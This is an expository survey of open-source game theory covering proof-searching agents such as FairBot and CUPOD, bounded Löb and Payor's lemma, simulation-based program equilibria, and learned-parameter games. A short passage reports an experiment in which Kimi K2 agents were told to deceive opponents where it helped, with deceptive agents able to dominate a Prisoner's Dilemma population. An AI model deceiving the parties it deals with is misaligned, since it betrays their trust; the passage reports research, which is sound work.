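### FairBot against CUPOD

FairBot cooperates if it proves that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD defects if it proves that FairBot defects. For the unbounded agents, we can work out the result on the chain of worlds. Every boxed statement is true at world 0, so FairBot cooperates there and CUPOD defects. Both agents' boxed statements are false at every later world, because CUPOD did not cooperate at world 0 and FairBot did not defect. FairBot therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates, each because its proof search fails.

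Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for bounded agents but could not prove it. If the two programs were perfect mirror images, one would expect them to take opposite actions, and only the conjectured outcome would be possible because FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Exchanging C and D in the source code turns each program into the other, but it does not exchange them inside the proof checker. A proof that one program defects might therefore be longer than the corresponding proof that its mirror image cooperates.

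Duclaux and colleagues overcame this by building the symmetry into their proof system. S has one constant for C and one for D, and its only axiom about them states that one is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. Sentences normally refer to a program by a code number, which the exchange would leave unchanged. They instead named each program by an expression containing the two constants, so that exchanging the constants also turns the name of FairBot_k into the name of CUPOD_k.

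So a search succeeds exactly when its mirror image does, which means FairBot_k and CUPOD_k must take opposite actions. Since FairBot_k is unexploitable, it defects and CUPOD_k cooperates. The result holds for every k, not just large ones, but it requires equal budgets and a proof system that is symmetric between C and D. If the axioms fixed C as 0 and D as 1, mirrored proofs could differ in length and the argument would no longer apply.

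The result also gives a less contrived example than AntiBot of a certificate that does not fit. CUPOD_k cooperates because its search fails. If a certificate of that failure were short enough to leave room within k symbols for the few extra lines needed to prove that CUPOD_k cooperates, FairBot_k would find that proof and cooperate. FairBot_k defects, so no certificate is that short.

### DIMCID and the other problems from 2022

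DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues showed that it can defect even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Critch and colleagues had presented that match as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. In logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate, whatever the opponent does. A short proof that DIMCID defects therefore yields a short proof of the conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. By bounded Löb, DIMCID then defects against every program once k is large enough.

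This also settles another of the 2022 problems, the match between FairBot and DIMCID. With a large budget, DIMCID defects, so FairBot cannot find a proof that DIMCID cooperates and defects too.

CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Critch and colleagues proved that for large budgets it cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot, but they left its match with CUPOD open. They ruled out only the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues matched each of the other three outcomes to a result of the two proof searches. If CIMCIC proves its conditional within k symbols, both cooperate. If CIMCIC's search fails but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. The chain of worlds gives this last outcome for the unbounded agents. For bounded agents the match remains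 undecided, because showing that either search succeeds would also settle the bounded consistency problem.

Critch and colleagues also asked for a bounded counterpart of GL that tracks the proof length needed for every box. Such a logic would extend their results from individual matches to modal agents in general. Unlike GL, it would have to assign lengths to proofs of statements such as ¬□_k⊥. The bounded consistency problem is the question of how short those proofs can be.

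## Arbitrary opponents and agents that do not search for proofs

Most of the matches so far are between programs that search for proofs, but players in a program game may submit any program. FairBot_k is unexploitable against any opponent and for any budget k, because that guarantee depends only on the soundness of its proof system.

FairBot_k cooperates with far fewer opponents, because it needs a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD_k and cooperates if the search fails. It cooperates with FairBot_k, but, as with DBot, FairBot_k can prove this only if a failure certificate fits within k symbols. Large neural networks are a more practical problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult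 or impossible to prove anything about such a program's output. FairBot_k would then defect even if the network cooperates.

### JustBot and the obstacles to optimality

An agent can be safe against every modal agent without being safe against every program. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot therefore take the same action against every opponent, and a modal agent must treat them alike. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, that agent cooperates with FairBot and therefore with JustBot.

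A program that compares source code can tell JustBot and FairBot apart. Suppose it cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot. PA easily proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with the program, but the program defects against JustBot. A limit on proof length would not protect JustBot, since the proof only has to verify a short comparison of texts. An agent that no modal agent can exploit may therefore still be exploited by other programs.

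No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while every other program gets at least 3.

The problem remains even if only modal agents may play. TrollBot, a modal agent, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot earn 1. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot or a JustBot in practice, and they leave open whether a useful definition of optimality exists. Program equilibrium avoids this problem because it requires only a best reply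 to one given program.

### Simulation with a random stop

A program can also respond to an opponent it cannot analyze by running it. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) uses a random stop to keep two such programs from simulating each other forever. The program, ε-grounded FairBot, has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against ε-grounded FairBot and copy the action it returns.

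When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain continues past n runs with probability (1 − ε)^n. This tends to 0 as n grows, so the chain halts with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. The last run returns C and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move.

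Two copies form a program equilibrium only if ε is small enough. Take payoffs of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. A player then gets 1 point, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player cooperates. Suppose that one player submits ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability q. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the other player's expected payoff is

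1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is less than 1/2, this payoff rises with q to a maximum of 2 at q = 1, so full cooperation is the best reply. If ε is greater than 1/2, DefectBot does better, earning 1 + 2ε. Equilibrium therefore requires 0 < ε ≤ 1/2. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives an upper limit on ε of 2/3.

ε-grounded FairBot is not quite unexploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long running times as one of the program's problems. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that formal proofs are much more efficient than simulations because they avoid this nesting. That is plausible for programs that check a proof they already have, but not for programs that search blindly, as FairBot_k does.

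### Cooperation between simulation and proof

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, and the original FairBot, which searches for proofs, cooperate with each other. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, whether it cooperates immediately or copies FairBot's action. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if ε-grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

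CIMCIC also cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. The original PrudentBot does not, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes PrudentBot's check to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The relaxed PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate if θ ≤ 1 − ε. If that condition holds and ε ≤ 2/3, any two of these four programs form a cooperative equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

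This result extends the modal theorems to an opponent that is not a modal agent, but Oesterheld assumes unlimited proof search. Proofs in PA also have to account for chance, so Oesterheld treats a random program as one that reads an infinite string of random bits. If ε is 1/2^n, for example, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates at once when the first n bits are all 0, so a proof needs to cover only two cases.

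The argument appears to carry over to limited proof lengths, because FairBot_k's code supplies the premise of Critch's bounded theorem. The relaxed PrudentBot should cooperate more easily with ε-grounded FairBot than with FairBot_k, because it can follow one short simulation to prove that ε-grounded FairBot usually defects against DefectBot, and so needs no failure certificate. In practice, though, ε-grounded FairBot would have to run its opponent's entire proof search.

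### Simulation with more than two players

With three players, ε-grounded FairBot may never halt. If each program simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. That is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the number of runs can grow forever.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one smaller than ε. If the count is 0, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs on copies of the sequence with some numbers removed from the start. Every simulated program then has a smaller count, so the nested simulations must end. The simulations form an imaginary history of play, and the program chooses its action based on that history, as a player in a repeated game would.

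They prove that these programs can sustain, in equilibrium, any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The programs halt with probability 1, but when ε is small their expected running time is infinite because they repeat the same simulations many times. Storing and reusing the results makes the expected time finite.

Without shared randomness, simulation cannot achieve everything that comparing source code can. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, but each may defect or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. If the others use the simulation program, a pirate who defects with probability 3/4 can expect at least 10.66 pieces, because the other two run separate simulations and cannot coordinate their punishment. Cooper and colleagues also prove a limit for simulation-based programs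 in general, but it is still unknown which equilibria such programs can reach.

The limit does not affect the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above, because a player's payoff there is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Simulation works well in all such games, even without shared randomness. These results concern conditional commitment in general and do not test the modal theorems, since the programs prove nothing about each other.

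### Payor's lemma

Critch's 2023 post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* keeps the proof search but changes what the agents try to prove. Let E be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. A group version of FairBot could search for a proof of E. Critch's agents search for a proof of □E → E, "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone does", and cooperate if they find one. If they all use the same proof system, their code guarantees □(□E → E) → E. Cooperation then follows from a lemma by James Payor:

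If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). This is true by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By line 1, a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This chains lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). PA has just proved line 4, so it can prove that a proof exists.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Critch estimates that deriving Löb's theorem and then using it to prove group cooperation takes about 18 lines. Payor's proof needs no auxiliary self-referential sentence. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that Payor's proof also does not use the rule □x → □□x, which states that whatever is provable is provably provable. The bounded version of that rule was the longest part of the Lean proof.

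A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* worried that the agents might cooperate even with a defector, because □E → E would be trivially true if PA could prove that E has no proof. This cannot happen with unlimited proof search, because by Löb's theorem PA proves □E → E only if it proves E. Critch's agents therefore behave just like agents that search for a proof of E, and they are unexploitable for the same reason. The new condition simplifies the proof of cooperation.

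Nobody appears to have published a bounded version of the lemma with the proof lengths worked out, and the commenter's worry is more serious in that version. Suppose an agent looks for a proof of □_n E → E with at most m symbols. For line 2 to work, m must be at least slightly larger than n, because turning a proof of E into a proof of □_n E → E adds a few symbols. Against DefectBot, E is false, so proving □_n E → E amounts to proving that E has no proof within n symbols. The agent cooperates with DefectBot if that proof fits within m symbols, which it does when m is much larger than n. When m is only slightly larger, whether it fits depends on the bounded consistency problem, whereas FairBot_k is safe at every budget.

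Payor's lemma may also work for agents that reason with probabilities, for which Löb's theorem fails. The reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes this only as a possibility.

### Programs written by people and language models

People who enter program tournaments often rely on much simpler checks. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for text meaning "I will cooperate with you". A defector could include the same text. Filan concedes that the strategy "doesn't actually quite make sense", but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when computation is limited.

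Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve large language models from 2024 and 2025 the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with all names replaced by random strings. These predictions can be wrong, so an agent that relied on them would not have FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

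In a second experiment, agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs for two repeated games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times. In each run, both agents wrote ten successive programs, and after the first, each agent could see its opponent's previous program.

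The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves instead of code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then modeled a population in which the more successful types of agent spread. Plain payoff maximizers took over in the coin game, while either the non-deceptive or the deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiment involved no formal proofs, so it does not test the modal theorems. It is also weak evidence for conditional commitment, because repeated play can support cooperation even when players cannot see each other's code.

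### Learned parameters

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces each program with a number. In its one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 chooses a number θ₁ from −5 to 5 and cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where θ₂ is player 2's number and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Player 2 cooperates with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The coupling γ sets how strongly each player's behavior responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts their own number in the direction that raises their own payoff.

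Raising θ₁ makes player 1 cooperate more, which lowers player 1's score, but it also makes player 2 cooperate more. If both players start near 0, they move toward cooperation when γ is above a threshold and toward defection when it is below. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43.

Cooperation reached this way is not always an equilibrium. At γ = 0.7, both players can end up at 5, where they almost always cooperate and earn about 3 each. If one player switches to −5, that player cooperates 18% of the time while the other still cooperates 82% of the time, which raises the first player's payoff to about 3.9. At γ = 1.5, no such switch raises a player's payoff.

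In these experiments, Todorov and colleagues fix γ in advance, so neither player can choose to ignore the other's number. They also let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond. Networks that started with a strong response reached cooperation, but those that started with none did not reach it reliably. The model shows how conditional commitment can affect learning in a game that already makes each player respond to the other. It contains no proofs and does not test the modal theorems.

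### Partly visible source code

The experiments of Duclaux and colleagues are closer to the modal theorems, because they use the proved outcomes of matches between bounded programs. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, in the form of a probability for each of eight programs, instead of the opponent's source code. The adapted FairBot_k adds up the probabilities of the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of caution. Transparency ranges from 0, where the belief contains no information about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly.

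More cautious programs, those with a higher α, need more transparency before they cooperate. When α = 0.8 and beliefs reflect how similarly the programs behave, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. When α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.14, or 0.07 if beliefs reflect similarity of source code instead. When α = 1, cooperation requires full transparency.

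FairBot_k can be exploited in this setting. Its proofs are still sound, but its actual opponent may be a defector to which it assigned low probability. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that partial information is useless if players can always change their program's action without changing what the opponent sees. Without randomization, mutual defection is then the only equilibrium outcome, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

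The exact thresholds depend on the choice of eight programs and on the assumption that no failure certificate fits within its budget. If the certificates fit, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold at which it begins.
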